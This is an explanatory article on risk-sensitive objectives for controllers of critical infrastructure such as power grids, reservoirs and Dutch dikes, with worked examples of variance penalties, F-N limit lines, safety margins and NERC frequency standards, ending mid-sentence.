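# Risk-sensitive objectives for AI systems that control critical infrastructure

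## AI controllers in infrastructure and what they are told to optimise

A risk-sensitive objective is a goal for an automatic controller that depends on how much its results may vary, or on how bad the worst of them may be, as well as on their average. Designers usually consider only the average. They assign a penalty to each kind of failure or wasted expense, add the penalties up, and look for the controller with the lowest expected total. This works well where errors are small and frequent, because good and bad days average out over time. In a power grid or a water network, one bad day can mean a blackout or a flood, so the case for counting risk separately is stronger.

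Such networks are usually called critical infrastructure. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, call decisions in them critical because safety, health and economic stability depend on them. Their examples are electricity, railways and air traffic. Water supply also belongs on the list, as does the cooling of large data centres, because communications and much of the economy now depend on those centres. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) compare the failure of an AI model at a bank, which may cause a needless fraud alert, with the failure of a control system at a utility, which may cut off power or water.

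### Advice and action

An AI system that controls infrastructure takes over work that an operator or an older automatic controller used to do. On a power grid, it may set how much power each generator delivers, which engineers call dispatch, or switch lines to reroute current. In a water network, it sets pumps and gates, and in a cooling plant, it sets the chillers' target temperatures.

Safety depends largely on whether the system's output goes to a person or straight to the equipment. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a range of arrangements. At one end, the AI gathers information and makes suggestions, and the operator carries out every action. At the other, the AI runs simple functions alone, and the operator steps in when something fails. In between, the AI and the operator act side by side.

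GridOptions advises human operators and is one of the first AI tools in the control room of a transmission system operator, a company that runs a high-voltage grid. It proposes ways to relieve overloaded lines up to 24 hours ahead. It shows operators several plans with their advantages and drawbacks, because people tend to trust a single recommendation too much or too little. Leyli-abadi and colleagues reported that, as of 2025, the tool was not integrated with the control room's other software and still needed a way to quantify its uncertainty.

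A large AI model called Lingxi had worked on Shenzhen's power grid for a year by September 2026, according to *国内首个超大城市电网调度大模型“天璇-灵曦”在深圳运行满周年* (2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily (科技日报). Lingxi filters the 20,000 to 30,000 alarm signals that arrive each day, so a dispatcher who used to watch about 750 a day now watches fewer than 50. It also checks a switching order in under a minute, where a person took half an hour. During 2026 it began taking part in the automatic restoration of power after faults, which now takes 1.5 minutes on average for 10-kilovolt equipment and leaves a person little time to weigh each step. The same system therefore advises dispatchers on one task and helps carry out another. The grid company's figures measure speed and workload, but not how often the filter hides an alarm that mattered.

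The clearest cases of learned controllers acting on their own are in cooling. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports live experiments by DeepMind and Google at two facilities, with energy savings of about 9% and 13%. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026), the agent set temperatures directly and handed control back when it found no safe action. Later evidence is more limited than the marketing suggests. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14–21% in one production data centre, and notes that an earlier figure of 40% for Google's cooling drew criticism for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. According to Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres*, a trial due to start in July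 2026 will predict server temperatures and adjust the cooling to match.

People still make most of the important decisions. *迎峰度夏迎来“AI调度员” “AI+能源”加速落地应用* (2026), an article in the Economic Information Daily (经济参考报), reports that Chinese industry insiders expect AI to assist and humans to decide for a good while yet. In the United States, utilities use AI for tasks such as forecasting demand and prioritising maintenance. Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* that inconsistent output and output that nobody can audit limit wider use.

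### Where the objective sits

An objective can enter an AI controller at different points, and this affects who can read it and how easily anyone can change it.

Reinforcement learning applies the objective during training. A program tries actions in a simulator, receives a score after each one, and gradually adjusts its policy, the rule for choosing an action from what it observes. Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, trained a program to relieve congestion on a simulated grid of 118 substations and 186 lines. It observed the line loads and the state of generators and consumers, and could change the grid's connections every five minutes. Its score was based on the accumulated overload on the lines, which training reduced. A separate optimiser adjusted the output of the generators. In earlier simulated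 tests, the two together reached a survival rate of 82%, against 75% for the optimiser alone, and cut the cost of adjusting generators by 60%.

Once training ends, the running system contains only the policy, not the score used to train it. A designer who wants a more careful policy has to change the score and train again, or build something around the policy. Fuxjäger and colleagues added a setting that lets operators favour switching lines over adjusting generators, but this changes the choice of remedy and not how the policy treats risk. Rawat gives the standard aim of reinforcement learning as maximising expected return, which is the same as minimising expected cost when cost is the negative of return, so a designer who changes nothing gets a policy tuned to the average.

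An optimiser that re-plans has an explicit objective. The standard method is model predictive control, in which the program repeatedly finds the best plan under that objective for a limited period, carries out the first step, and plans again with fresh data. Machine learning is used to make the forecasts. A 10-gigawatt complex of hydropower, wind and solar plants on the Yalong River in Sichuan works in broadly the same way. In July 2026 its operator launched an AI model that links forecasts of river inflow, wind and sun to the dispatch of the plants. Xinhua's *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation* (2026) reports that inflow analysis and planning, which used to take one to two hours, now take about ten minutes, and that forecasts are around 5% more accurate. The forecasts reach 60 days ahead, but 经济参考报 reports that their average accuracy is only somewhat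 over 70% from the eleventh day on.

When the program solves a formula afresh for each decision, an engineer can add a term for risk and see its effect the same day. The forecasts must give a range of possible values, however, because an optimiser that receives a single number for next week's inflow has no variance to penalise. A more accurate forecast also does not guarantee a better decision. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that studies of data-centre cooling rarely connect the accuracy of a prediction to the energy it saves.

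A language-model agent reads a request in ordinary language, chooses software tools to call, such as a power-flow simulator or an optimiser, and combines their results. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) presents agents that use a transmission operator's study tools in this way, with human checkpoints. What such an agent pursues comes partly from its training and partly from its written instructions, and any solver it calls has its own objective. In *新研究提出大模型智能体电网调度框架*, 朱 (2026) describes a research framework from South China University of Technology that addresses this mainly through restrictions. The agent's output must stay within a set of safe actions and respect equipment limits, the grid must be able to survive the loss of any one component, and a person must be able to take over. Putting a risk-sensitive objective into the solver does not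 by itself ensure that the agent calls the solver or gives it the right inputs.

### A reservoir that must not overflow

One small picture is enough to fix the vocabulary, most of which follows Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, a survey of risk in automatic control. Think of a reservoir behind a dam. The *state* x_t is the amount of water in it on day t. The *action* u_t is the amount that the controller releases, and the *disturbance* w_t is the inflow from rain and snowmelt, which nobody controls. As long as the water stays below the brim, the next day's state is

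x_{t+1} = x_t + w_t − u_t.

A *policy* specifies how much water to release in each state, for example "above 80% full, open the gates halfway". Each day has a cost, such as electricity lost when water bypasses the turbines or damage when the dam overflows. The *total cost* C is the sum of these daily costs over a season. Because the inflow is random, C is random too, and the same policy can have a low total cost in one season and a high one in another. Choosing a policy therefore means choosing a probability distribution of C.

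Take some invented figures. Out of 100 simulated seasons under one policy, 90 cost €1 million each, 8 wet ones cost €4 million, and in 2 the dam overflows at a cost of €39 million. The *expectation* E[C] is the average:

0.90 × 1 + 0.08 × 4 + 0.02 × 39 = €2 million.

The *variance* Var[C] is the average squared distance from that mean:

0.90 × 1² + 0.08 × 2² + 0.02 × 37² = 28.6,

in squared millions of euros. Its square root, the standard deviation σ, is about €5.3 million. The two overflow seasons alone supply 96% of the variance. A *quantile* is the lowest cost that covers a given share of seasons; the 95% quantile here is €4 million, since 90 seasons cost less than that and 98 cost no more. The *tail* is the rare, expensive end of the distribution, where the floods are.

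Trained controllers also carry a risk of rare but severe failures. Fuxjäger and colleagues drew up switching plans for their simulated grid, then changed the wind so that the forecasts behind the plans were wrong. The switching still reduced congestion in more than three quarters of cases, but in a small share it left lines far more overloaded than they would have been without switching.

### Three attitudes to the same distribution

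Wang and Chapman group the ways of judging such a distribution into three categories. A *risk-neutral* designer considers only the expectation and scores the reservoir policy at €2 million, the same as a policy that cost exactly €2 million every season. A *worst-case* designer scores the reservoir policy by the most harmful outcome that disturbances within stated bounds can produce. If no flood can be worse than those simulated, that score is €39 million, however unlikely the outcome.

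The *risk-averse* designer falls between these two, accepting a somewhat higher average in exchange for a smaller spread or a less severe tail. Designers can express this preference in many ways, which give different numbers. For this policy, the mean plus one standard deviation is €7.3 million, while the average over the worst 5% of seasons, known as conditional value at risk, is €18 million. Wang and Chapman hold that the right measure depends on the application.

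Worst-case design is the traditional choice where safety is at stake, and it is credited with great success in aerospace. It suits problems where the designer can bound the disturbances with confidence, the bounds do not shift unexpectedly, and the resulting policy is not too cautious to use. These conditions are hard to meet for a reservoir. Nobody knows how large a storm can get. If the designer uses the largest storm on record as the bound, a bigger one may come, and the guarantee will not cover it. If the designer picks an enormous bound to be safe, the controller has to keep the reservoir nearly empty all season, and the town gives up most of its stored water and power to guard against a storm that may never arrive.

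Risk-averse objectives do not need a hard bound, but most of them need probabilities instead. This is a weakness because someone who does not know the maximum possible rainfall may not know much more about how often extreme storms occur.

### Two things called a variance penalty

The simplest risk-sensitive objective adds a penalty on variance, and people use the phrase for two different things.

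For an engineer who runs a grid or a water network, variance may mean the variance of a physical quantity, such as the frequency of the grid, the flow in a pipe, or the level h_t of the reservoir. The designer adds a term λ·Var[h_t] for each day to keep the level near its average, where λ sets how much variance matters. In finance and much of reinforcement learning, variance means the variance of the total cost C, and the designer minimises E[C] + λ·Var[C]. This mean-variance objective has its roots in Harry Markowitz's work on investment portfolios in the 1950s. The two weights have different units, euros per square metre for the level and one over euros for the cost, so a value of λ chosen for one cannot be reused for the other.

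The variance of the reservoir's level and the variance of the season's cost can also move in opposite directions. If an operator released each day exactly what flowed in, the level would not vary, but every storm would pass straight through to the town downstream, and the season's cost would vary with the weather. If the operator instead drew the reservoir down before each storm and let it refill afterwards, the level would vary a great deal, but the cost might hardly change from one season to the next.

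Part of the confusion comes from a popular cost function. Suppose each day's cost is the squared distance of the level from a target h*. Its expectation splits into two parts:

E[(h_t − h*)²] = Var[h_t] + (E[h_t] − h*)².

A controller that minimises this expected cost penalises variance in the level, but it is still risk-neutral because its objective depends only on the mean of C. The linear-quadratic regulator, a classic controller for linear systems with a quadratic cost, is one example. Adding a penalty on Var[C] would also penalise variation between seasons in the sum of squared deviations.

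## Why the best average can be the wrong choice

Suppose a designer has to choose between two policies for running a pumping station. Policy A costs 100 on an ordinary day, but on one day in a thousand, at random, something fails and the day costs 10,100. Policy B costs either 110 or 120, with equal chance, and never anything worse. These are invented figures, in thousands of euros. On average, A is cheaper:

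E[C_A] = 0.999 × 100 + 0.001 × 10,100 = 110

E[C_B] = 0.5 × 110 + 0.5 × 120 = 115

The spreads are very different:

Var[C_A] = 0.999 × 10² + 0.001 × 9,990² = 99,900, so σ is about 316

Var[C_B] = 5² = 25, so σ is 5

A risk-neutral designer picks A and saves 5 a day on average. A designer who adds a penalty of λ times the variance compares 110 + 99,900λ with 115 + 25λ, and prefers B once λ exceeds 5/99,875, or about 0.00005. If the penalty is k times the standard deviation instead, B wins once k exceeds 0.016. So even a slight dislike of spread reverses the choice. Whether the designer should have it depends on how many days there are to average over and on the consequences of a bad day.

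### When the average is the right guide

The standard defence of expected cost is that good and bad outcomes average out for someone who faces many independent events (Rockafellar and Royset, 2015, *Engineering Decisions Under Risk-Averseness*). People often apply this argument to governments, which own many structures and plan over long periods.

Choosing the policy with the best average works well for a company with 100 such pumping stations that fail independently of each other. Under Policy A, the company should expect 36 or 37 bad days a year across all its stations. A would cost more than B only in a year with 55 or more bad days, which happens about once in 400 years. In a typical year, A saves the company more than €180 million compared with B.

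The same choice looks riskier for an owner with only one station. A single bad day makes A the more expensive policy for that year, and 31% of years have at least one. A still costs less on average, but the owner may wait a long time to see the saving.

Besides many independent repetitions, the argument requires a cost figure that includes every consequence that matters and an owner who can absorb a loss and carry on. If the first bad day would bankrupt the station's owner, the chance of getting through ten years under Policy A is 0.999 to the power of 3,650, or 2.6%. A bankrupt owner would not receive the savings that Policy A would have earned in later years.

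### Where infrastructure departs from this

Infrastructure failures are often not independent. If one storm can knock out all 100 stations, or if they all run copies of the same trained policy and it has a blind spot, the company in effect owns one very large station, and owning more stations no longer spreads the risk. A is again the more expensive policy in 31% of years, and a bad day costs about €1 billion.

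Jongejan (2008) points to the same problem in estimates of flood deaths in *How safe is safe enough?*, a thesis on Dutch safety policy. The Netherlands divides its low-lying land into dike rings, areas that each have their own flood defences. The national estimate he presents assumes that when one ring fails, no other does, which is optimistic because a single storm can flood several. Accounting for this lowers the estimated probability of small disasters and raises that of very large ones.

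Failures can also spread. When a power line trips, its current moves to neighbouring lines, which may then overload and trip as well. Losing ten lines this way can do far more than ten times the damage of losing one, so even a careful estimate of the cost per failed line will be too low for the worst days. Some losses are also permanent. A utility can replace a burnt-out transformer from next year's budget, but savings made on ordinary days cannot make up for deaths.

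For some quantities, an average means very little. A dike fails when water rises over its top, even if the average water level is below it. Rockafellar and Royset make the same point about structures, where stress, displacement or cracking that is tolerable only on average is usually unacceptable. Engineers in these fields normally limit the probability of failure instead. The operating limits on a grid's frequency are similar thresholds.

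### Pricing the catastrophe properly

A critic of risk aversion can answer that Policy A looked attractive only because someone underestimated the loss on the bad day. Once illnesses, lawsuits and permanent business closures are included, the extra loss may be 15,000 rather than 10,000. Policy A then costs 115 on average, the same as B, and if the loss is any larger, a risk-neutral designer chooses B. On this view, the objective was fine, and the designer should have worked on the cost estimate instead.

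This is a strong objection, partly because a variance penalty on a rare loss turns out to be a price increase in disguise. Let L be the extra loss on a bad day and p its probability. When p is small, the variance is close to pL², so

E[C] + λ·Var[C] ≈ ordinary cost + p·(L + λL²).

The penalty therefore adds λL² to the loss. With λ = 0.00005 and L = 10,000, it adds 5,000, which raises the loss to 15,000, the value at which the two policies tie. A water company, its customers and its regulator can debate whether a flooded district costs 15,000, but they would probably struggle to debate whether λ should be 0.00005.

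The Delta Committee, which advised the Dutch government after the 1953 flood, included a price for grief and loss of life in its calculations. According to Jongejan, it did this by doubling the economic damage. Doubling the extra loss in the pumping example would raise A's average to 120 and make B the better choice.

Jongejan adds that a risk-neutral calculation for dikes assumes that everyone behind them has full insurance at a fair price. People who dislike risk and cannot buy such insurance suffer more than their expected loss. Private insurance against large floods was not available in the Netherlands when he wrote, and elsewhere insurers charge a multiple of the expected loss to cover rare disasters. He likewise counts losses at a multiple of their expected value. In his example, which uses fictitious figures, a multiple of five raises the best dike height from 5.5 metres to about 6.

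The reply to the critic is that some consequences never get a price. Rockafellar and Royset accept that people can have poor reasons for being risk-averse, but they regard an "inability or unwillingness to model certain consequences" as harder to overcome. A town may lose half its people after a flood, or a country may lose faith in its water authority, and no accepted method converts either loss into euros. *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding*, which takes the economic approach, concedes that the choice of a flood standard is ultimately political because it involves such non-material issues. A designer who minimises an average cost that omits these losses is in effect pricing them at zero. A penalty on large losses is a crude correction, but it is probably more accurate than a price of zero.

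Even so, Rockafellar and Royset warn that risk aversion should not replace proper modelling of the consequences. They want engineers to take their models of cost and probability as far as they can before choosing an attitude to risk. Dutch river dikes show why the order matters, because no value of λ would have revealed how likely they were to fail. Engineers had designed many of them for water levels with a probability of 1 in 1,250 a year. According to the textbook chapter *Flood risk evaluation*, a later national study found that the probability of failure was often nearer 1 in 100, largely because water can seep under a dike or its slope can give way before the river reaches the top.

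Small errors in probability also matter. If the bad day under Policy A has a probability of 0.0015 instead of 0.001, the two policies tie on average. Rockafellar and Royset show that a risk-neutral person who doubts the probabilities can make the same choices as a risk-averse person who trusts them, so some apparent disagreements about values are really about data.

### Spread as a cost: the Dutch dikes

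The mathematician David van Dantzig gave the risk-neutral answer for the dikes of South Holland in 1956. He added the cost of raising a dike to the present value of the flood damage to be expected behind it, and looked for the height at which the sum was lowest. Suppose each extra B metres of height divides the yearly probability of flooding by e, about 2.7. If I is the cost of a metre of height, r the discount rate and L the damage from one flood, the best probability is

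P = I·B·r / L.

*Flood risk evaluation* puts I at 40.1 million guilders a metre, B at 0.33 metres, r at 0.015 and L at 24.2 billion guilders. These values give a flood probability of about 1 in 125,000 a year. The Committee nevertheless advised a standard of 1 in 10,000, which PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, attributes to the large uncertainties in the analysis. The two numbers measure slightly different things, since the standard refers to the water level that a dike must withstand, and planners expected the dikes to fail less often than once in 10,000 years.

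In 1997 Slijkhuis and colleagues proposed a risk-averse version. As *Flood risk evaluation* describes it, they replaced the expected damage E(D) with

E(D) + k·σ(D),

where k runs from 0 to 3. This looks like a modest adjustment, but for rare floods it is enormous. If a flood causes damage L with probability P, the expected damage is P·L, while the standard deviation is about L·√P. The second is larger than the first by a factor of 1/√P, which is 100 when P is 1 in 10,000. Setting k = 1 therefore multiplies the counted risk by about 100, and the rarer the flood, the larger the factor.

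With k = 1 in van Dantzig's dike calculation, and the standard deviation discounted in the same way as the mean, the optimal flood probability falls from 1 in 125,000 to roughly 1 in 4 billion a year. The dikes would have to be about 3.4 metres higher, which would cost about 137 million guilders more and remove expected damage with a present value of about 13 million. No record of sea levels can support a claim about a storm that rare. Multiplying the price of a flood by five in the same formula instead would raise the dikes by only about half a metre. Anyone who uses the standard deviation in this way needs a k far below 1, or a very good reason for choosing a larger one.

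Dutch advisers proposed a similar rule for deaths, with k = 3. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter in the university's online textbook, gives the national criterion as

E(N) + k·σ(N) ≤ 100·β,

where N is the number of deaths a year from an activity. The factor β is higher for risks that people choose, such as mountain climbing, and lower for risks that others impose on them. The chapter compares a system that kills one person with probability 0.01 a year and a system that kills 100 people with probability 0.0001. Both have an expected 0.01 deaths a year. Their standard deviations work out at about 0.1 and 1, so with k = 3 they score 0.31 and 3.01, and the rule treats the rarer, larger accident as almost ten times worse.

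### Limit lines for large accidents

Regulators of chemical plants more often draw a line on a graph. For every number of deaths n, they estimate F(n), the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least n people, and require

F(n) ≤ C / n^α.

On a graph with logarithmic axes, the limit is a straight line with slope −α. Accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times rarer if α is 1, and a hundred times rarer if α is 2. Regulators call this extra strictness risk aversion. TU Delft gives the Dutch values for industrial plants as C = 0.001 and α = 2, so a plant may have an accident with ten or more deaths at most once in 100,000 years, and one with 100 or more deaths at most once in 10 million years.

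The idea has roots in nuclear safety. *Estimating Farmer's risk aversion* (Momal, 2014) credits the early safety analyst Farmer with building a form of risk aversion into the diagram named after him. But the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 introduced expected value into risk analysis as the meaning of "risk", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and the two approaches have competed ever since.

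Høj's *F-N Criterion lines* converts the slope into money to show how heavily it weights large accidents, starting from 7 million Swiss francs for a single death. With α = 2, an accident with 100 deaths counts as 70 billion francs, where simple addition would give 700 million. With α = 3, an accident with 1,000 deaths counts as 7,000 trillion francs, many times what the whole world produces in a year. Høj argues that if large accidents do extra harm, analysts should model that harm directly. This is the same argument the critic made, and it is hard to answer for slopes as steep as 3.

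The translation is only approximate, though. Jongejan shows that limit lines do not fit well with expected utility, the standard theory of choice under risk. The same line would suit plants with different mixes of accidents only if the decision-maker regarded every fatal accident as equally bad, however many people it killed.

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, made a more basic complaint, that the lines give unreasonable and inconsistent judgements. The judgements are unreasonable because they depend only on the point where a system comes closest to the line, or crosses it furthest. In Høj's example, which uses a line of slope −1, a system with one possible accident that just reaches the line has an expected 0.01 deaths a year. A system that touches the line at every number of deaths up to 1,000 has an expected 0.075.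 Both are just acceptable, though the second kills 7.5 times as many people on average.

*FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) illustrates the inconsistency with two systems. One has an accident that kills 10 people with a frequency of 0.1 a year, and the other has an accident that kills 100 with a frequency of 0.01 a year. Each is exactly on the limit F(n) ≤ 1/n. If they are treated as one system with both allowances, the limit becomes 2/n. Accidents with at least 10 deaths then have a frequency of 0.11 a year against a limit of 0.2, so the combined system uses only 55% of its allowance. The danger is the same, but the limit now appears to leave room for more. Jongejan reports that moving flights between two airlines, or splitting a factory into smaller legal entities, can change a verdict in the same way.

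This counterexample uses a slope of −1, which regulators call risk-neutral, so the fault is in how a limit line works, not in risk aversion. Evans and Verlander prefer to minimise expected disutility, the average harm from accidents, which lets a regulator count one accident with 100 deaths as worse than 100 accidents with one death each.

The Dutch rule with k·σ also fails their test, because the variances of independent systems add but their standard deviations do not. A variance penalty therefore passes the test for independent systems. When one storm can destroy two plants, the variance of their combined cost is greater than the sum of the two variances. That is inconsistent on a strict reading of the test, but a regulator has good reason to worry more about plants that can fail together.

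Dutch law mixes risk-neutral and risk-averse approaches. Jongejan found in 2008 that the government was averse to large accidents at chemical plants but gave each death equal weight when it compared the costs and benefits of dikes. If a single flood death were valued at €1 million, 100 deaths would count as €100 million under equal weighting and €10 billion under quadratic weighting. *The Cost of Risk Aversion* (Prevaes, 2023) explains that the flood standards in force since 2017 combine a minimum level of safety for every resident, a risk-neutral cost-benefit analysis, and a risk-averse assessment of large numbers of deaths.

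Prevaes also surveyed people about flood risks and included their preferences in the calculation, which lowered the permitted flood probabilities roughly tenfold and added €37 per resident a year in costs. Much of the change came from people overrating small probabilities, and the same survey found that they barely distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000. A regulator who adopted the tighter standards would therefore be acting partly on people's misjudgment of the odds, as well as on their dislike of disaster.

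## Keeping physical quantities steady so that they stay within limits

The oldest reason for penalising variance is that a steadier quantity can be kept closer to its limit without crossing it more often, which usually saves money. This reason has little to do with attitudes to disaster.

Take a power line whose load must stay below 100% of its rating. The load X varies around an average μ with a standard deviation σ of 2 percentage points, and the operator accepts a 0.1% chance of a breach. The margin is the distance between the average and the limit. If the load follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, it has a 0.1% chance of being more than 3.09 standard deviations above its average. The margin must therefore be

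3.09 × 2 = 6.2,

and the line can run at 93.8% on average. If better control or better forecasts cut σ to 1, the margin halves to 3.1 and the average can rise to 96.9%. The same line then carries about 3% more power at the same risk.

This gain lasts only as long as σ stays low. If the new controller fails, or unusual weather makes its forecasts worse, σ could return to 2 while the average is still 96.9%. The chance of a breach would then rise from 0.1% to about 6%. An operator who uses all of a controller's steadiness to raise the average therefore has to notice quickly when σ rises.

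### How much margin is enough

The figure of 3.09 depends on the bell curve. An engineer who knows only the mean and the variance can use Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution:

P(X − μ ≥ a) ≤ σ² / (σ² + a²).

For any t ≥ 0, the square (X − μ + t)² is at least (a + t)² whenever X − μ is at least a. The expected value of that square is σ² + t², so the probability that X − μ is at least a cannot exceed (σ² + t²)/(a + t)². Choosing t = σ²/a minimizes this bound and proves the inequality.

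Setting the right-hand side equal to the accepted probability p and solving for a gives the margin:

a = σ·√((1 − p)/p).

For p = 0.1%, the square root is 31.6. With σ = 2, the margin is 63.2, so the line could run at only 36.8% of its rating. Halving σ to 1 reduces the margin to 31.6, so the line could run at 68.4%.

Some distributions need a margin ten times the normal one. The worst case is a quantity that stays just below its average almost all the time and jumps far above it one time in a thousand. Policy A at the pumping station had exactly this pattern. Its bad day cost 9,990 more than its average day, which is 31.6 standard deviations. Equipment that works perfectly until a switch sticks behaves similarly.

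Engineers usually know a little more about the distribution than its variance. *Security Constrained Optimal Power Flow with Distributionally Robust Chance Constraints* (Roald, Oldewurtel and colleagues, 2015) gives the margins for different assumptions. If the distribution has a single peak, the margin for small p is σ·√(4/(9p) − 1). If it is also symmetric, the margin is σ·√(2/(9p)). The table gives the number of standard deviations that each assumption requires.

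| What the engineer assumes | 10% chance of breach | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 1.28 | 2.33 | 3.09 |
| Single peak, symmetric | 1.49 | 4.71 | 14.9 |
| Single peak | 1.86 | 6.59 | 21.1 |
| Only mean and variance known | 3.00 | 9.95 | 31.6 |

It is reasonable to assume that errors in forecasts of demand, wind and sun have a distribution with a single peak, because actual values tend to cluster around the forecast. This assumption is less safe for short-term electricity trading, where Roald and colleagues note that deviations can follow almost any distribution.

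In every row the margin is proportional to σ, so halving σ halves the margin whatever the engineer assumes. But the margins differ more between rows as the accepted probability falls. At 10% the most cautious margin is a little over twice the normal one, and at 0.1% it is ten times as large. Safety limits mostly concern small probabilities, where the variance alone gives the least guidance on how large the margin should be.

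### Minimum-variance control and the quadratic cost

Paper mills were among the first plants to improve their set points, the values that a controller aims for, by reducing variation. *Computer Control of a Paper Machine* (Åström, 1967) describes an early attempt to apply linear stochastic control theory to an industrial process, including experience with the controller on line. The handbook entry *minimum variance mv control* explains that because paper must not be thinner than the customer's minimum, the mill has to set the average thickness above it by a margin that depends on the variance. Lower variance therefore lets the mill use less material.

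A small invented model shows how this works. Let y_t be the deviation of the paper's weight from its set point, u_t the controller's correction, and e_t a fresh random disturbance with a standard deviation of 1 gram per square metre:

y_{t+1} = 0.9·y_t + u_t + e_{t+1}.

With no correction, each deviation fades slowly while new ones arrive, and the variance settles at 1/(1 − 0.9²) = 5.3, which is a standard deviation σ of 2.3 grams. The minimum-variance controller predicts the next deviation, 0.9·y_t, and cancels it by setting the correction u_t = −0.9·y_t. Only the new disturbance is left, so σ falls to 1 gram. No controller can do better, because that disturbance arrives after the correction is set. If corrections take one step longer to reach the paper, two disturbances get through before the controller can respond, and the best possible σ is 1.35 grams.

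If the customer's minimum is 80 grams and the mill accepts a 0.1% chance of falling below it, the average must be 87.1 grams without control and 83.1 with it, assuming normally distributed disturbances. With control, the mill therefore uses nearly 5% less fibre. *Papermaking Adaptive Control* reports that lower variance also saves energy and increases production. It describes a problem that learned controllers share. The machine behaves differently for each grade of paper, in ways that a fixed correction table cannot capture, so the controller's model has to adapt.

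Minimum-variance control pays no attention to how hard the controller works. The standard cost in linear control adds that. For the reservoir described earlier, let x be the deviation of the stored volume from its target, u the release above the average inflow, and w the deviation of the inflow from its average. The designer minimises the long-run average of

E[q·x² + r·u²],

where q and r are weights. As the earlier split of a squared deviation showed, each expected square is a variance plus a squared offset. With many quantities at once, the expected cost of the state is mᵀQm + trace(QΣ), where m is the vector of average deviations, Σ their covariance matrix and Q a matrix of weights. The controller holds the averages on target, so what remains is a weighted sum of variances. A designer who trains a reinforcement-learning agent on its squared distance from a set point is using the same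 kind of penalty, whether or not anyone calls it one.

The best rule for the reservoir is to release a fixed fraction K of the deviation each day. With q = 1, the weight r sets the trade-off:

| Weight on releases, r | Fraction released, K | Variance of volume | Variance of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 1.17 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 2.14 | 0.16 |

Both variances are multiples of the inflow's variance. With r = 0 the rule is minimum-variance control, and all the variation in the inflow reaches the town downstream a day later. With r = 10 the flow below the dam varies much less, but the volume has more than twice the variance and needs a margin about 46% larger.

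This cost function doesn't include the limit, so a deviation of 5 counts the same whether the brim is 6 away or 60. It also counts the same whether the reservoir is too full or too empty. An engineer still has to set the target far enough below the brim to leave room for the remaining variation.

The size of the disturbances also has no effect on the rule, because K depends on q and r but not on how much the inflow varies. If the climate changes and the inflow's standard deviation doubles, the rule stays the same, although the volume now varies twice as much and needs twice the margin. (An exponential version of the cost does make the rule depend on the size of the disturbances.) A team that relies on a quadratic cost therefore needs to check the volume's spread separately and move the target when the spread grows.

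### The frequency of the North American grid

A power grid's frequency, normally 60 hertz in North America, rises when generators supply more power than customers use and falls when they supply less. Rules limit the frequency's average variability, but the rule-makers found that such a limit misses some problems.

North America has four separate grids, called interconnections. Texas and Quebec each have a single operator that balances supply and demand, while the Eastern and Western grids are divided into many areas with their own operators. Each operator monitors its area control error (ACE), the number of megawatts by which its area supplies too much or too little. The ACE includes the help the area owes others when the grid's frequency is off target.

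In 1997 the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) introduced new control performance standards. According to NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), the instruction was that frequency should not vary more than it had in the past. Engineers measured the error in the Eastern grid over ten-minute averages and found a root mean square, the square root of the average squared error, of 5.7 millihertz (mHz). They multiplied this by √10 to get a target for one-minute averages:

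5.7 × √10 ≈ 18 mHz.

That scaling assumes that the errors in successive minutes are independent, but the one-minute error in the East was only about 10 mHz, so errors must have persisted from one minute to the next. NERC kept the looser figure anyway, because a target of 10 mHz would have put half of the Eastern areas in breach on the first day. The targets are 18 mHz in the East, 21 in Quebec, 22.8 in the West and 30 in Texas.

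Control Performance Standard 1, or CPS1, turns the target ε into a score for each area:

CPS1 = 100% × (2 − CF),

where CF is the average of [ACE/(10·|B|)] × ΔF, divided by ε². Here ΔF is the frequency error and B is the area's frequency bias, the help in megawatts that it owes for each 0.1 hertz of error. The average runs over one-minute values for twelve months, and the score must be at least 100%, so CF must not exceed 1.

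In Texas, the ACE is the frequency error converted into megawatts. CF is then the mean-square frequency error divided by ε², and the rule requires a root-mean-square error of at most 30 mHz. In the East, one area's unplanned exports are another's unplanned imports, so these cancel when the areas' errors are added. If every area there scored exactly 100%, the root-mean-square frequency error would be exactly 18 mHz.

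CPS1 measures how much a single area's error moves together with the frequency error of the whole grid. When frequency is low, an area's score falls if it supplies too little power and rises if it supplies too much, because the extra power helps the grid. This is a sensible way to share responsibility for a common quantity, but errors that help half the time and hurt half the time cancel out in the average.

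NERC gives an example of two areas that both score about 160%. Demand in the second is noisier, so its one-minute scores vary much more and include some very bad minutes. A third area has sold 100 megawatts for an hour, and delivers it by generating 200 for the first half-hour and nothing for the rest. It also scores about 160% if the frequency fluctuates normally. The grid operator therefore cannot tell from the average score which of the three will cause trouble on a bad day.

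Averaging over a year can also hide short, severe deviations. An area that normally scores 160% could spend half an hour at −700%, and its yearly score would fall only to 159.95%. The mean-square target for frequency has the same problem. If the Eastern grid just met this target and its errors were normally distributed, its frequency would be more than 54 mHz off schedule for about 24 hours a year. Without the assumption of normally distributed errors, the target would allow deviations this large for up to one-ninth of the year, or about 41 days.

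NERC's first attempt to deal with shorter periods was a companion rule, CPS2. It kept each area's average ACE over ten minutes within fixed bounds, mainly to prevent excessive flows on transmission lines. NERC now describes several faults in it:

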